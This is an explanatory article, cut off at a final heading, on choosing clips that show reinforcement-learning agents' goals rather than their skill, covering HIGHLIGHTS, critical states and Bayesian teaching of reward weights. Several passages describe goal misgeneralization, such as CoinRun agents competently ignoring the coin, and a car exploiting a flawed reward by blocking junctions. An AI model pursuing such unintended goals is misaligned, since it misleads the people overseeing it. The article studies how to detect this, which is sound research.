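# Choosing examples of behaviour that show what a reinforcement-learning agent is trying to do

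## Goals, skill and summaries of behaviour

A behaviour summary is a small set of short recordings, chosen from everything an artificial agent does to show a person how it behaves in general. The agents here are trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring in more reward over time. Such a program can become very good at its task without containing any explanation of why it chooses one action over another. Most summaries so far have aimed to show how well an agent performs. Summaries can also show what the agent is trying to achieve, but this often requires different recordings.

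*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) starts with the example of a self-driving car that has to change lanes quickly to make a right turn. The car brakes suddenly and merges behind another vehicle instead of speeding up to get in front of it. Passengers who know that the car drives defensively expect this, but others may be frightened.

At every moment the car is in some *state* (its position and speed, the lanes, the cars around it) and takes some *action*, such as braking or steering. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A *trajectory* is a run of consecutive states and the actions the car takes in them, and a *clip* is a trajectory shown to a person. The *situation* is just the road layout and the other traffic, not what the car does there.

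The *reward function* scores states and actions, and training pushes the policy towards the highest possible total. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of features of the drive, such as efficiency and distance from other cars. More weight on distance makes the car drive defensively, while more weight on efficiency makes it start cutting people off.

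A *Q-value* is the total future reward that the agent expects from taking a particular action in a particular state and following its policy afterwards. Suppose the car puts braking at 10 and accelerating at 4, with its other options in between. The gap of 6 is the *state importance*, which Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used to pick clips automatically:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

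where a ranges over the actions open to the agent in state s. In their example, a choice between two city turnings with similar arrival times has low importance, and the choice whether to leave a motorway has more, because a missed exit costs a lot of time. A Q-value lumps safety, time and everything else that the reward function counts into one number, though, so a large gap marks high stakes and leaves open what they are.

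### Why people watch a summary

Amir and Amir object to introducing people to an agent by playing back everything it has done. They argue that much of the footage is dull (they imagine a car stuck in traffic for an hour) and that people who face a long recording give up early or stop paying attention, possibly just before the part they needed. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a single goal.

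Footage also shows only situations that happened to arise. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, point out that even a very experienced driver has never encountered many of the states an autonomous car might face, such as a child running out after a ball or a tyre exploding on a nearby car. Nobody can review all such states one by one.

A summary therefore has a *budget*, the number and length of the clips it may contain. Amir and Amir allowed five clips of 40 states each, drawn from 50 simulated games of Ms. Pac-Man. Very short clips would save room, but one second of driving reveals little. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, fixed the total number of states instead, so longer clips meant fewer of them; one of their summaries divided 24 states into six clips of four. Because the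 budget is so small, including a clip that shows one thing well usually means leaving out a clip that would have shown another, so whoever makes the summary has to know what it is for.

### What an agent pursues and how well it performs

*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) draws the distinction that organises this subject. It observes that some methods help people understand an agent's goals, and that these select trajectories by how informative they are about the agent's typical behaviour. The paper's own summaries, tried out on agents that play the arcade game Frogger, concern the agent's aptitude for a task, so they are built from situations relevant to its performance. From here on, *competence* means how well an agent achieves a given task and where it fails, and a *goal* is what its behaviour aims at across situations.

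Amir and colleagues distinguish between understanding an agent's goals and judging its skill when they list ways to evaluate a summary. To test whether viewers understand the reward function, an experimenter can ask about the agent's goals or how it values different states of the world. To test whether viewers can judge performance, the experimenter can ask which of several agents would do better at a task, or where an agent has blind spots.

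Not every researcher separates summaries that show an agent's goals from summaries that show its skill. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers and counts 13 works that summarise a policy through sequences of states and actions. He says the main objective of 12 of them is to give an overview of the policy's strengths or weaknesses. Those 12 include work by Huang and colleagues that was meant to communicate what a car is optimising.

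A skilled agent can pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still ran competently to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. A summary drawn from the training levels would have shown the agent clearing the obstacles and reaching the coin, so viewers would have judged its competence correctly but misjudged its goal.

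In the reverse case, a car might have a goal that puts safety first but a policy that misjudges gaps. Its near-misses would look reckless but come from poor control. Langosco and colleagues likewise count CoinRun agents that die or get stuck as capability failures, separately from agents that run past the coin. A later paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), sets a stricter test for a wrong goal. The system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, and its behaviour must fit some other goal.

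More skill does not correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans ahead with a model of its surroundings. A better model would probably make the agent less clumsy in unfamiliar places, but if it scores its plans by a biased reward, the better model can also make it more effective at reaching the wrong goal. In practice, it can be hard to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill, because a wrong goal may itself lead to poor performance in real-world settings, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cautions.

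### Three meanings of "goal"

The designers of the CoinRun agents would say that the agents' goal was to get the coin. In this sense, an agent's goal is its *training reward*, the function that somebody wrote down and trained the agent to maximise. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They give each of four Ms. Pac-Man agents a different reward, one of which favours losing lives quickly, and treat that reward as the agent's true goal.

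Someone who had watched the CoinRun agent only on the test levels would say its goal was to move right. Langosco and colleagues call the reward that an agent appears to optimise its behavioural objective, and they define it through probability. They start with a prior over possible reward functions and weight each one by how likely the observed trajectory would be under it. To avoid attributing a goal to every policy, they also compare two broader explanations of the trajectory, that it comes from something optimising a reward and that it comes from a policy with no such aim. More than one objective can fit the same behaviour. Heading for the tall wall at the end of the level would also account for what the CoinRun agent did, and it took further experiments to favour "move right".

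The *attributed goal* is the one a viewer infers, and it may match neither of these. In *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025), people watched videos of an agent learning to cross a grid of ice and holes. They inferred that it was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not encode safety. In a second study, with a cleaning robot and a robot arm, some participants saw no goal at all. The studies show that viewers supply aims of their own, but the samples were small (nine people, then 34) and the agents were still learning, so we can't estimate from them how often people misread a finished policy.

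From here on, *goal* without qualification means the reward function that best accounts for the agent's behaviour across situations. A goal summary succeeds to the extent that the attributed goal matches this function. Experimenters often compare the attributed goal with the training reward instead, which is convenient because the training reward is the only one of the three that they know for certain. This comparison is valid only where the agent learned to pursue the training reward.

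### Typical goals and typical behaviour

The phrase "typical behaviour" in Sequeira and Gervasio's distinction should not be taken to mean that a summary of goals should show what the agent does most often. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a car alone on a motorway drives at the speed limit and stays in its lane however it trades efficiency against distance from other cars, so people can learn nothing about the trade-off from this typical behaviour. Nor can they learn about it from watching the car move into an empty lane. If another vehicle is in that lane, an aggressive car speeds up and cuts in, while a defensive one brakes and merges behind. Amir and Amir also reject a summary made of uninterrupted motorway driving, but because people would learn very little from it about how the car would act in more important scenarios.

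How much a clip reveals about the agent's goal depends on what the viewer might otherwise believe. The *candidate goals* are the goals a viewer might attribute to the agent before seeing the summary, and an *informative situation* is one in which agents with different candidate goals would act differently. A situation can be important without being informative. When a child runs into the road, state importance is very high because the wrong action would be disastrous, yet a defensive car and an aggressive car should both brake. The clip shows that the car can stop, but it reveals little about the car's goal unless the viewer had seriously considered that the car might ignore pedestrians.

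Situations that reveal an agent's goal can be rare in its ordinary experience, and that rarity may be why the agent acquired an odd goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, describe a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner mostly require the same moves. They call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for reaching the corner is also optimal for reaching the cheese. They prove that, with scores from 0 to 1, a policy that always heads for the corner can still count as nearly optimal if the share of distinguishing mazes in training is no larger than the shortfall in score that training tolerates.

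Randomly chosen clips, like the training, rarely include mazes that distinguish the intended goal from an unintended one. If one maze in fifty does so, five random clips have about a one-in-ten chance of including one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training methods that seek out the mazes where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. These methods made the error less common but did not always eliminate it, so anyone making a summary may still be dealing with a skilled agent that has an unintended goal.

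### How a viewer gets from clips to expectations

A viewer has to use a handful of clips to predict what an agent will do in situations that no clip showed. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is one model of how viewers do this. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces behaviour from a reward function, while the inverse problem is to find a reward function under which the observed behaviour would have been best. An observer who sees a car cut in front of another can rule out the idea that it values keeping its distance above everything else, keep the candidate reward functions that still fit, and work out what a car with one of those goals would do at the next junction. Several candidates usually remain, since different trade-offs can produce the same manoeuvre. Huang and colleagues expect viewers only to understand the trade-offs qualitatively, not to write down the function or score individual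 actions.

In *imitation learning*, the observer remembers what the agent did in the states they were shown and predicts similar actions in similar states, with no concept of reward or goal, as Lage and colleagues put it. Someone who has twice seen the car brake behind a lorry expects it to brake behind the next one, and may be right every time without knowing what trade-offs the car is making. The weakness of this approach is its reliance on similarity. The imitator has little to go on in a state that resembles nothing in the clips, and two states that look alike may call for different actions under the agent's actual goal.

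Lage and colleagues cite psychological evidence that people reason about behaviour both by inferring goals and by copying, and their own experiments suggest that people use different methods in different contexts. This complicates *machine teaching*, which means choosing examples that will lead a given learner to a known right answer, because whoever selects the clips has to assume how the viewer reasons. One or two clips that rule out the rival trade-offs might be enough for a viewer who infers goals exactly. A viewer who copies probably needs more *coverage*, meaning at least one example of each distinct strategy the agent uses, such as the car merging behind as well as cutting in.

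## Deciding whether the audience needs goals or competence

A passenger watching clips of a self-driving car wants to know what it will do at the next busy junction, while a safety driver watching the same clips wants to know where it will fail. In *Agent Strategy Summarization*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018) give three reasons people need to know how an agent behaves: to choose between interchangeable systems, to work alongside one, and to decide how much autonomy to give it. They argue that a summary should be relevant to the viewer's purpose, so whoever picks the clips has to start from the question the viewer must answer.

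### Four viewers and their questions

The passenger has to predict how the car will behave in traffic that none of the clips showed. She needs to know its goal, because a skilled car may drive either defensively or aggressively. This assumes that somebody has already checked that the car can drive.

An operator behind the wheel of a test car often has only a second or two to decide whether to take over. The operator mainly needs to know whether the car can handle the situation ahead, and especially where it is likely to fail. The car's goals matter less often. For example, a car that skilfully squeezes past a cyclist may be doing exactly what its reward favours, but the operator may still want to stop it.

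A buyer choosing between cars that all have the same goal only has to find the one that achieves it best. But if one manufacturer has tuned its car for short journeys and another for comfort, comparing the cars' skill can lead the buyer to the one that is better at something he doesn't want.

Developers who check a reward function know what they wrote but not what behaviour it will produce. Suppose a developer penalises collisions but forgets to penalise blocking a junction. A car that stops in the middle of the junction whenever traffic approaches may be collecting the maximum possible reward, which would make it competent by the developer's own measure. The developer needs to see the car's goal, and enough about its competence to tell whether an odd manoeuvre comes from the reward or from clumsy control. Towers and colleagues call debugging a core application of explanations for reinforcement-learning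 agents, and they test explanations by whether users can identify the agent's goal.

| Viewer | Question | What the viewer needs | Clips likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | What will the car do in traffic I haven't seen? | Goals, once someone has vouched for its competence | Traffic in which defensive and aggressive cars act differently |
| Operator | Should I take over now? | Mainly competence | High-stakes moments, including failures |
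| Buyer | Which agent should act for me? | Competence if the agents share a goal, otherwise both | The same situations for every agent |
| Developer | Did my reward function produce what I wanted? | Mainly goals, with enough competence to rule out clumsiness | Situations in which the intended goal and a likely mistake lead to different actions |

The table would be of little use if viewers merged an agent's goals and competence into one overall impression. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, found that people judge the two at least partly separately. They asked 400 people online whether to leave a simulated drone in control or give up points to steer it themselves. The drone was either good or poor at photographing targets in bad weather, and it either took risks for a larger gain or avoided them. Half the participants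 believed that another person was steering it.

Participants saw the outcomes of five rounds of searching for targets, then moved on to two new tasks without feedback. Mapping required the same skill but involved no choice about risk, while fire-fighting required a new skill and involved a similar choice about risk. Among people who knew they faced a robot, ratings of its ability changed less from searching to mapping (0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1) than from searching to fire-fighting (0.17). Ratings of its appetite for risk changed more for mapping (0.22) than for fire-fighting (0.16). These differences are small, but they are consistent with people carrying separate beliefs about ability and appetite for risk from task to task.

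Participants used their beliefs about both the drone's ability and its intention when they decided whether to hand over control. Those who preferred the risky option were more willing to delegate to a drone they thought was risk-seeking, and cautious participants were less willing. A statistical model of these decisions fitted worse when the researchers removed the ability ratings, and worse still when they removed the intention ratings. Operators decide whether to leave a machine in control, so even they probably want to know something about its goals.

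People also confused the drone's intentions with its competence. When the drone was cautious and incompetent, 22.5% of the participants who knew it was a robot thought it was cautious and capable, as did 52.5% of those who believed a person was steering. Xie and colleagues point out that this drone tended to choose the safer option and therefore succeeded more often. The drones' intentions differed only in appetite for risk, and participants read descriptions and saw results instead of watching clips.

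### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

Most automatic selection methods serve people who need to judge competence. HIGHLIGHTS, the method of Amir and Amir, is a common starting point for later work. It looks for states with high importance, meaning a large gap between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values. With the settings that Amir and Amir used, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the agent in simulation and keep its latest 40 states and actions in memory, dropping the oldest as each new one arrives.
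2. Compute the importance of each new state.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, reserve a place for this state. If it already has five, compare the new state with the least important one in the summary, and replace that clip if the new state is more important.
4. Let the simulation run for ten more states, then save the 40 in memory as the clip. The viewer sees 29 states of build-up, the important state, and the ten that follow.
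5. After adding a clip, consider no other state until 50 states have passed, so that clips don't overlap.
6. Continue through 50 simulated games and show the five clips that remain.

Because the algorithm selects states while the agent is acting, nobody has to store all 50 games. But the waiting period makes it skip a state that comes 20 steps after one it has added to the summary, even if the later state is far more important, and the first state's clip ends too early to show it.

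A larger weakness is repetition. If the most important moments in a game are all narrow escapes from ghosts, the summary may consist of five of them. Amir and Amir therefore wrote a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which changes the comparison in step 3. It finds the clip whose important state is most similar to the new one, for example by measuring the distance between lists of numbers describing each state. It replaces that clip if the new state is more important.

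Suppose a summary contains four escapes with importance 80 or more and one clip of the agent reaching a power pellet, with importance 30. A new escape arrives with importance 85. Plain HIGHLIGHTS removes the power pellet clip because its importance is the lowest in the summary. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new escape only with the most similar old one, so it keeps the power pellet clip.

### Choosing the better Pac-Man player

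Amir and Amir tested the summaries on agents that played Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game. The player earns 10 points for an ordinary pellet and 50 for a power pellet, which also lets the player eat ghosts for a while, at 200 points each. They trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and these scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average, so the researchers knew which agent was better in every pairing.

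Participants first learned the rules and passed a quiz on them. They then watched summaries of two agents side by side, both made with the same selection method, and chose the agent they would like to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. The clips did not show the score, so participants had to judge the agents by how they played.

The first experiment, with 40 people, compared HIGHLIGHTS with two simpler ways to choose the five clips. One took the first clips from the agent's play, as if the viewer had watched until time ran out. The other drew clips at random from the whole recording, which favours the states that the agent visits most. The odds of choosing the better player were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. If half of the viewers chose correctly with random clips, the second ratio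 would mean that about 70% did so with HIGHLIGHTS.

The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only when participants compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game agent. Amir and Amir think that the two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, while the weakest and the strongest differed so much that random clips were enough. But clips from the start of the game were especially misleading when participants compared the weakest agent with the strongest. Participants often described the strongest agent as taking risks, and the researchers suspect that it took more of them early in the game, which viewers who saw only the opening apparently mistook for poor play.

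A second experiment, with 48 people, compared plain HIGHLIGHTS and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with random clips. The odds of a right choice were 3.06 times as high with plain HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.15 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did significantly better than plain HIGHLIGHTS only on the hardest pair, the agents with 200 and 400 games of training, where the odds ratio was 4.2. Participants often explained their choice by citing a clip in which ghosts caught the weaker agent, or one in which the stronger agent ate ghosts.

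These experiments are good evidence that important clips help people rank agents' skill at a task they already understand. They did not test whether such clips would reveal an unfamiliar goal. Every participant knew what a Pac-Man player is supposed to do, and the agents differed in training time, so nobody had to work out that an agent was pursuing a different goal.

### Critical states and the decision to take over

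A passenger who reads that a car has driven a million miles without an accident still doesn't know which states it can't handle. This is the problem that Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, set out to solve. In most states, they argue, the outcome is similar whatever the robot does. A *critical state* is one in which the choice of action matters a great deal, such as when the car in front brakes hard. Their measure compares the best action with the average one and counts a state as critical if

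max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t,

where t is a threshold that the researchers choose.

The critical-state measure differs from the HIGHLIGHTS measure when only one action is bad. Suppose a car has four actions with Q-values of 10, 9, 9 and 4. The gap between best and worst, which HIGHLIGHTS uses, is 6, but the gap between best and average, which the critical-state measure uses, is only 2 because most of the actions are good. With values of 10, 4, 4 and 4, the first gap is still 6 but the second rises to 4.5. The critical-state measure therefore gives more weight to moments when few actions work.

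Huang and colleagues also give a version for policies without Q-values, which looks for states where the policy nearly always picks the same few actions. An ordinary policy may do this everywhere, so they train the agent with a bonus for acting randomly. This encourages it to act consistently only where the choice matters much to its reward. In practice they found Q-values more reliable, because a policy can exploit quirks of the simulator to earn the bonus.

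People can use the critical states to decide whether to accept a self-driving car and when to take over from it. They can refuse to use a car that treats an empty crossing as critical or takes the wrong action at a red light. If they accept the car, they can still take over in moments that they consider critical but that were missing from the set they saw.

The first test of this idea used Pong. Huang and colleagues built five sets of critical states by hand instead of taking them from trained policies, so that each set had at most one error. One set was correct, one lacked a state that mattered, two included a state that did not belong, and one showed the paddle moving the wrong way. A sixth group of participants saw no states and was told only that the policy wins 95% of the time. The 72 participants then rated their trust in the policy and decided whether they would take control at six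 moments in the game.

A wrong action lowered trust sharply compared with the correct set. Missing or unnecessary critical states did not lower it significantly, although there were weak signs that participants who saw those sets would take control more often. Participants were also cautious in general, and almost half of those who had seen the correct set would still have taken over in a critical moment, even though they had watched the policy handle similar ones.

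The main study asked 60 people to judge two trained policies for motorway driving. The better policy had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once every 700 time steps on average. The worse one had trained for 3,000 iterations and crashed once every 640 steps, but it failed in a few simple traffic scenarios that the better one could handle. Some participants saw ten critical states from each policy, which the researchers picked from ten clusters to avoid near-duplicates. Others saw a minute of ordinary driving, or the policies' actions in random states.

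Only people who had seen critical states chose to take control significantly more often from the worse policy. They also tended to trust the better policy more, but this difference was not statistically significant. The result is useful for the operator, who must intervene at the right moment. Both policies had learned from the same reward, which encouraged forward progress and penalised closeness to other cars, poor lane position and sharp steering. The study therefore tested whether viewers could recognise a difference in competence, as the Pac-Man experiments did.

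### How important clips can hide a goal

A defensive and an aggressive car both brake for a child in the road, and such emergencies can crowd more revealing moments out of a summary. If both cars have a Q-value of 0 for braking and −100 for driving on, the gap is 100 for each. At an occupied lane, the defensive car's Q-values are 8 for merging behind and 2 for cutting in, a gap of only 6. The aggressive car's are 5 and 9, a gap of 4. If the simulations contain five such emergencies, well spaced, HIGHLIGHTS will fill both summaries with emergency stops. The viewer will learn that both cars brake for children, but not that they merge differently.

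The numbers are invented, but the problem arises wherever one action is disastrous under every plausible goal, because the size of the disaster puts those states at the top of the list. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out the same problem in comparing agents. States that are important to one agent are likely to be important to another, so two agents can have similar HIGHLIGHTS summaries even if their overall abilities differ greatly. If the summaries show different states, viewers can't tell what the other agent would have done in those states, so the paper proposes showing clips of states where the two agents disagree.

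HIGHLIGHTS-DIV only partly prevents emergency stops from crowding out other clips. If a clip of the occupied lane enters the summary early, emergency stops that look different will not displace it. But if five emergencies fill the summary first, the algorithm compares the lane change with the most similar emergency and leaves it out, because the lane change scores 6 and the emergency scores 100. The diversity rule also measures how much states look alike, and two emergencies that look very different can be equally uninformative about the car's goal.

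Milani, Topin and colleagues, whose survey of explainable reinforcement learning has the same title as Saulières's, make the related criticism that measures of importance tend to pick out extreme behaviour, in states where the agent could do much worse than its best action. They consider this useful for high-stakes applications but unhelpful for understanding how the agent's behaviours fit together, especially when the clips come from widely separated moments. A passenger trying to infer one trade-off from several manoeuvres needs to see how those manoeuvres fit together.

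Defenders of importance can reply that it is calculated from the agent's own Q-values, so the choice of clips partly reflects what the agent values. If a car's reward gave no weight to pedestrians, a child in the road would produce no large gap between Q-values, and the summary would probably leave that situation out. Huang and colleagues imagine a car whose critical states are red lights, a pedestrian on a crossing and an empty crossing. A viewer who saw these clips might suspect that the car responds more to the crossing than to the person, and would be right to worry about pedestrians elsewhere on the road.

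This reply has some merit, but a missing clip is informative only to a viewer who knows how the algorithm chose the others and expected to see the missing one. If there is room for only five clips, it may be missing because five other states had larger gaps. In the Pong study, the set that lacked a critical state did not significantly reduce people's trust, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that to spot such omissions, viewers must correctly guess what else the robot would treat as critical.

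Even a strange choice of clips may have nothing to do with the agent's goals. Two of the worse driving policy's critical states were wrongly labelled critical, although it had the same reward as the better policy and had only trained for less time. Amir and Amir warn that poor agents may fail to recognise states that people would consider important. As one remedy, they suggest combining importance values from several agents. This should help an operator, who needs to see dangerous moments even if this agent doesn't recognise them, but the clips would then reveal less about what this agent values.

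### Different questions, different summaries

A master's thesis at Washington State University provides direct evidence that the best explanation depends on the question. In *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, Pierson trained eight agents on Ms. Pac-Man and used four of them in a study with 232 people. She adapted HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to produce video summaries and to collect data about how the agents played, which she used to build a second kind of explanation. Each participant received the video, the data-based explanation or both, and answered questions about two agents.

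The questions covered four tasks: predicting an agent's next moves, identifying the parts of the maze that were important to it, identifying risks to it, and assessing its overall capabilities. The data-based explanations led to more correct answers, but how much each explanation helped depended on the context. A summary good for judging an agent's ability may therefore be a poor choice for predicting its next move.

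Pierson's study is stronger evidence for matching explanations to questions than for any particular row of the table. It compared videos with another kind of explanation, whereas someone making a video summary must choose between clips. Asking which parts of the maze mattered to an agent is close to asking about its goal, but an agent might value a corridor because it leads to pellets or because it leads away from ghosts. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) is closer to the developer's question, because participants ranked agents' priorities after seeing either important or frequently visited states.

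Asking viewers whether they feel well informed is a poor way to find out which summary they need. Pierson found that people's reported trust in an assessment did not directly correspond to their performance, and she recommends measuring the two separately. Similarly, when Amir and Amir asked participants to compare the 400-game and 2,000-game agents, participants chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. The researchers suspect that people who watch a short summary don't realise what it has left out. A passenger who has seen five flawless emergency stops could feel well prepared and still be startled the first time the car cuts in.

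## Choosing situations that rule out other goals

To predict how the car will merge, a passenger needs clips of situations in which a car with another goal would act differently. Huang and colleagues find such situations automatically. They model what the passenger would believe after each clip and pick the clips that should bring her belief closest to the car's real goal.

### The teaching objective

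In symbols, the weighted sum of features that makes up the car's reward is

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + …,

where each φ measures one feature of the drive and each w is the weight on that feature. The simulated car had five features: how close it came to the other car, how sharply it changed speed, how far it strayed from its initial speed, how much it turned, and how far it remained from its destination. Its weights on these were −64, −0.1, −1, −0.1 and −0.5. The −64 doesn't mean that the car was timid. Huang and colleagues rescaled the other four features to run from 0 to 1 but not closeness, and they describe the car as not overly cautious. A passenger who read the five weights could easily get the wrong idea, which is one reason to show her clips.

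A candidate goal is one possible list of weights, w, and the true goal is the list w* that the car really uses. In any situation, each candidate has a best trajectory, the one that earns the most total reward under its weights. The viewer starts with a probability P(w) for each candidate. After n clips, Bayes' rule gives her new probabilities:

P(w | clips) ∝ P(w) × P(clip 1 | w) × … × P(clip n | w).

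Here P(clip | w) is how plausible she would find the clip if the car's goal were w. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing each product by the sum of all the products turns them into probabilities. The teaching objective is to choose situations E₁, …, Eₙ that maximise

P(w* | the car's clips in E₁, …, Eₙ).

The algorithm chooses only the situations. The car drives as it normally would in each one, so no clip contains a manoeuvre staged for the viewer.

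The simulator had 21,216 situations, all on a three-lane motorway with the agent's car and one other car. In most of them, the agent never had to respond to the other car. The rest fell into three classes, depending on whether the other car was in the lane the agent was trying to enter, in front of the agent, or behind it. In each class, the agent had two main options. With a car in front, for example, it could stay behind or change lanes to pass.

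There are about 5 × 10³⁶ ways to choose ten situations from 21,216, far too many to check, so Huang and colleagues choose greedily. At each step, their algorithm adds the situation whose clip most raises the probability of w*, given the clips already chosen. It stops after ten clips, or earlier if no further clip would raise the probability.

### Eliminating candidates or reducing their weight

The result now depends on P(clip | w), the part of the formula that describes how the viewer reasons. The simplest rule is exact elimination, which sets P(clip | w) to 1 if no other trajectory in that situation would earn more reward under w, and to 0 otherwise. A single clip that isn't the best possible under a candidate goal therefore rules out that goal permanently.

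Under this rule, the algorithm picked just one clip in the driving simulator. It found a situation in which every wrong candidate's best trajectory differed at least slightly from the car's, so a viewer with perfect judgement would need to see nothing else. A passenger is unlikely to notice the smallest of these differences, let alone work out which trajectory is best for each possible list of weights. Huang and colleagues therefore relax the rule in two ways. Both use a distance d between the trajectory in the clip and the candidate's own best trajectory in the same situation:

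- *Elimination with a tolerance.* The viewer drops a candidate only if d is larger than some threshold τ.
- *Down-weighting.* The viewer multiplies the candidate's probability by e^(−λd), where λ sets how strongly a mismatch counts. Candidates that fit badly become unlikely but never disappear.

The distance can be the reward, under the candidate's reward weights, that the car would lose by driving as it does in the clip. It can also be the average physical gap between the two trajectories over time. A cruder measure is 0 if both trajectories follow the same strategy, such as merging behind, and infinite otherwise. With this measure the two rules give the same result, because an infinite distance reduces the weight given to a candidate to zero.

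*Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify* (2014), a paper on teaching people to classify images, makes a similar distinction. Some models assume that learners immediately discard any hypothesis that an example contradicts, while others make less strict assumptions.

The values of τ and λ strongly affect the summary. If τ is too large, most clips eliminate nothing, and if it is too small, one clip eliminates almost everything. Huang and colleagues chose the values that produced the most distinct clips, provided that the probability of the true goal rose by at least 0.1 between the first clip and the last. They did this because they expected people to benefit from several examples, but they had not yet measured how viewers reason. Their later tests with people did favour elimination with a tolerance on physical distance.

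### A car with three possible goals

Suppose a passenger thinks that the car may put time first, put distance from other cars first, or balance the two. She considers all three equally likely, so each starts at 1/3. The truth is that the car balances them. Four situations are available for the summary:

| Situation | Time first | Balanced (true) | Distance first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child runs into the road | Stops | Stops | Stops |
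| Empty road | Drives at the limit | Drives at the limit | Drives at the limit |
| Wide gap ahead of a car in the next lane | Merges ahead | Merges ahead | Merges behind |
| Narrow gap ahead of a car in the next lane | Merges ahead | Merges behind | Merges behind |

The emergency has the highest state importance and the empty road is the most frequent situation, but neither helps the passenger tell the goals apart. The probability of the true goal therefore stays at 1/3 however many such clips the passenger watches.

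At the wide gap, the car merges ahead. A car that put distance first would have merged behind, so exact elimination rules out that goal and raises the probability of each of the other two to 1/2. At the narrow gap, the car merges behind, where a car that put time first would have merged ahead. Only the balanced goal is left, with a probability of 1. The passenger needs to see both clips, but can watch them in either order.

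With down-weighting, suppose each mismatch multiplies a candidate's weight by e^(−1), or about 0.37. After the wide gap, the weights are 1 for time first, 1 for balanced and 0.37 for distance first, so the balanced goal has a probability of 1/2.37, or about 0.42. After the narrow gap, the weight for time first also falls to 0.37, and the probability of the balanced goal rises to about 0.58. The passenger now thinks the correct goal is the most likely one, but is much less certain than under exact elimination.

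Repeating a clip adds nothing under exact elimination, because a candidate can be eliminated only once. Under down-weighting, repeats help, but they have to cover both situations. Two clips of each merge would raise the probability of the true goal to about 0.79. Two wide-gap clips and no narrow-gap clip would bring it only to 0.47, and no number of wide-gap clips alone could bring it above 1/2, because a car that put time first would also merge ahead in every one of them. Someone who can show four clips therefore has to judge how the audience learns before deciding whether two are enough.

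### Why greedy selection works

If all candidates start out equally likely and m of them remain after some clips, the true goal has a probability of 1/m. Raising this probability means eliminating wrong candidates. Each clip rules out the same candidates wherever it appears in the summary, but earlier clips may already have eliminated some of them. A clip therefore never eliminates more remaining candidates later in the summary than it would have earlier, and no clip brings a candidate back.

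Mathematicians call this pattern of diminishing returns *submodularity*. Because the number of wrong candidates eliminated follows this pattern, a greedy choice of k clips eliminates at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the number that the best possible k clips would eliminate. It is also safe to stop when no single further clip eliminates anything, because no combination of further clips will either.

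The guarantee applies to the number of wrong goals eliminated, so the viewer's final belief can still fall well short of the best possible. Suppose there are six wrong candidates, numbered 1 to 6, and the viewer will see two clips. Clip X eliminates 1, 2 and 3, clip Y eliminates 4, 5 and 6, and clip Z eliminates 2, 3, 4 and 5. A greedy algorithm picks Z first because it eliminates the most, and then either X or Y eliminates only one more. Five of the six are gone, which is close to the best possible, but the viewer still has one wrong goal to consider and gives the true goal a probability of 1/2. Showing X and Y would have raised that probability to 1.

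The probability of the true goal doesn't itself have diminishing returns. In the car example, the first merging clip raised it by 1/6 and the second by 1/2. This doesn't harm the method, because fewer wrong candidates always means a higher probability, so the clip that rules out the most wrong candidates also raises the probability most.

Huang and colleagues' argument assumes that candidate goals start out equally probable and are eliminated when they don't match a clip, but something similar holds when mismatched candidates are only down-weighted. The true goal always matches the clip and keeps its full weight. A mismatch lowers a wrong candidate's weight by 0.63 if that weight is still 1, but by only 0.23 if an earlier clip has already cut it to 0.37.

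### All the rewards that fit one policy

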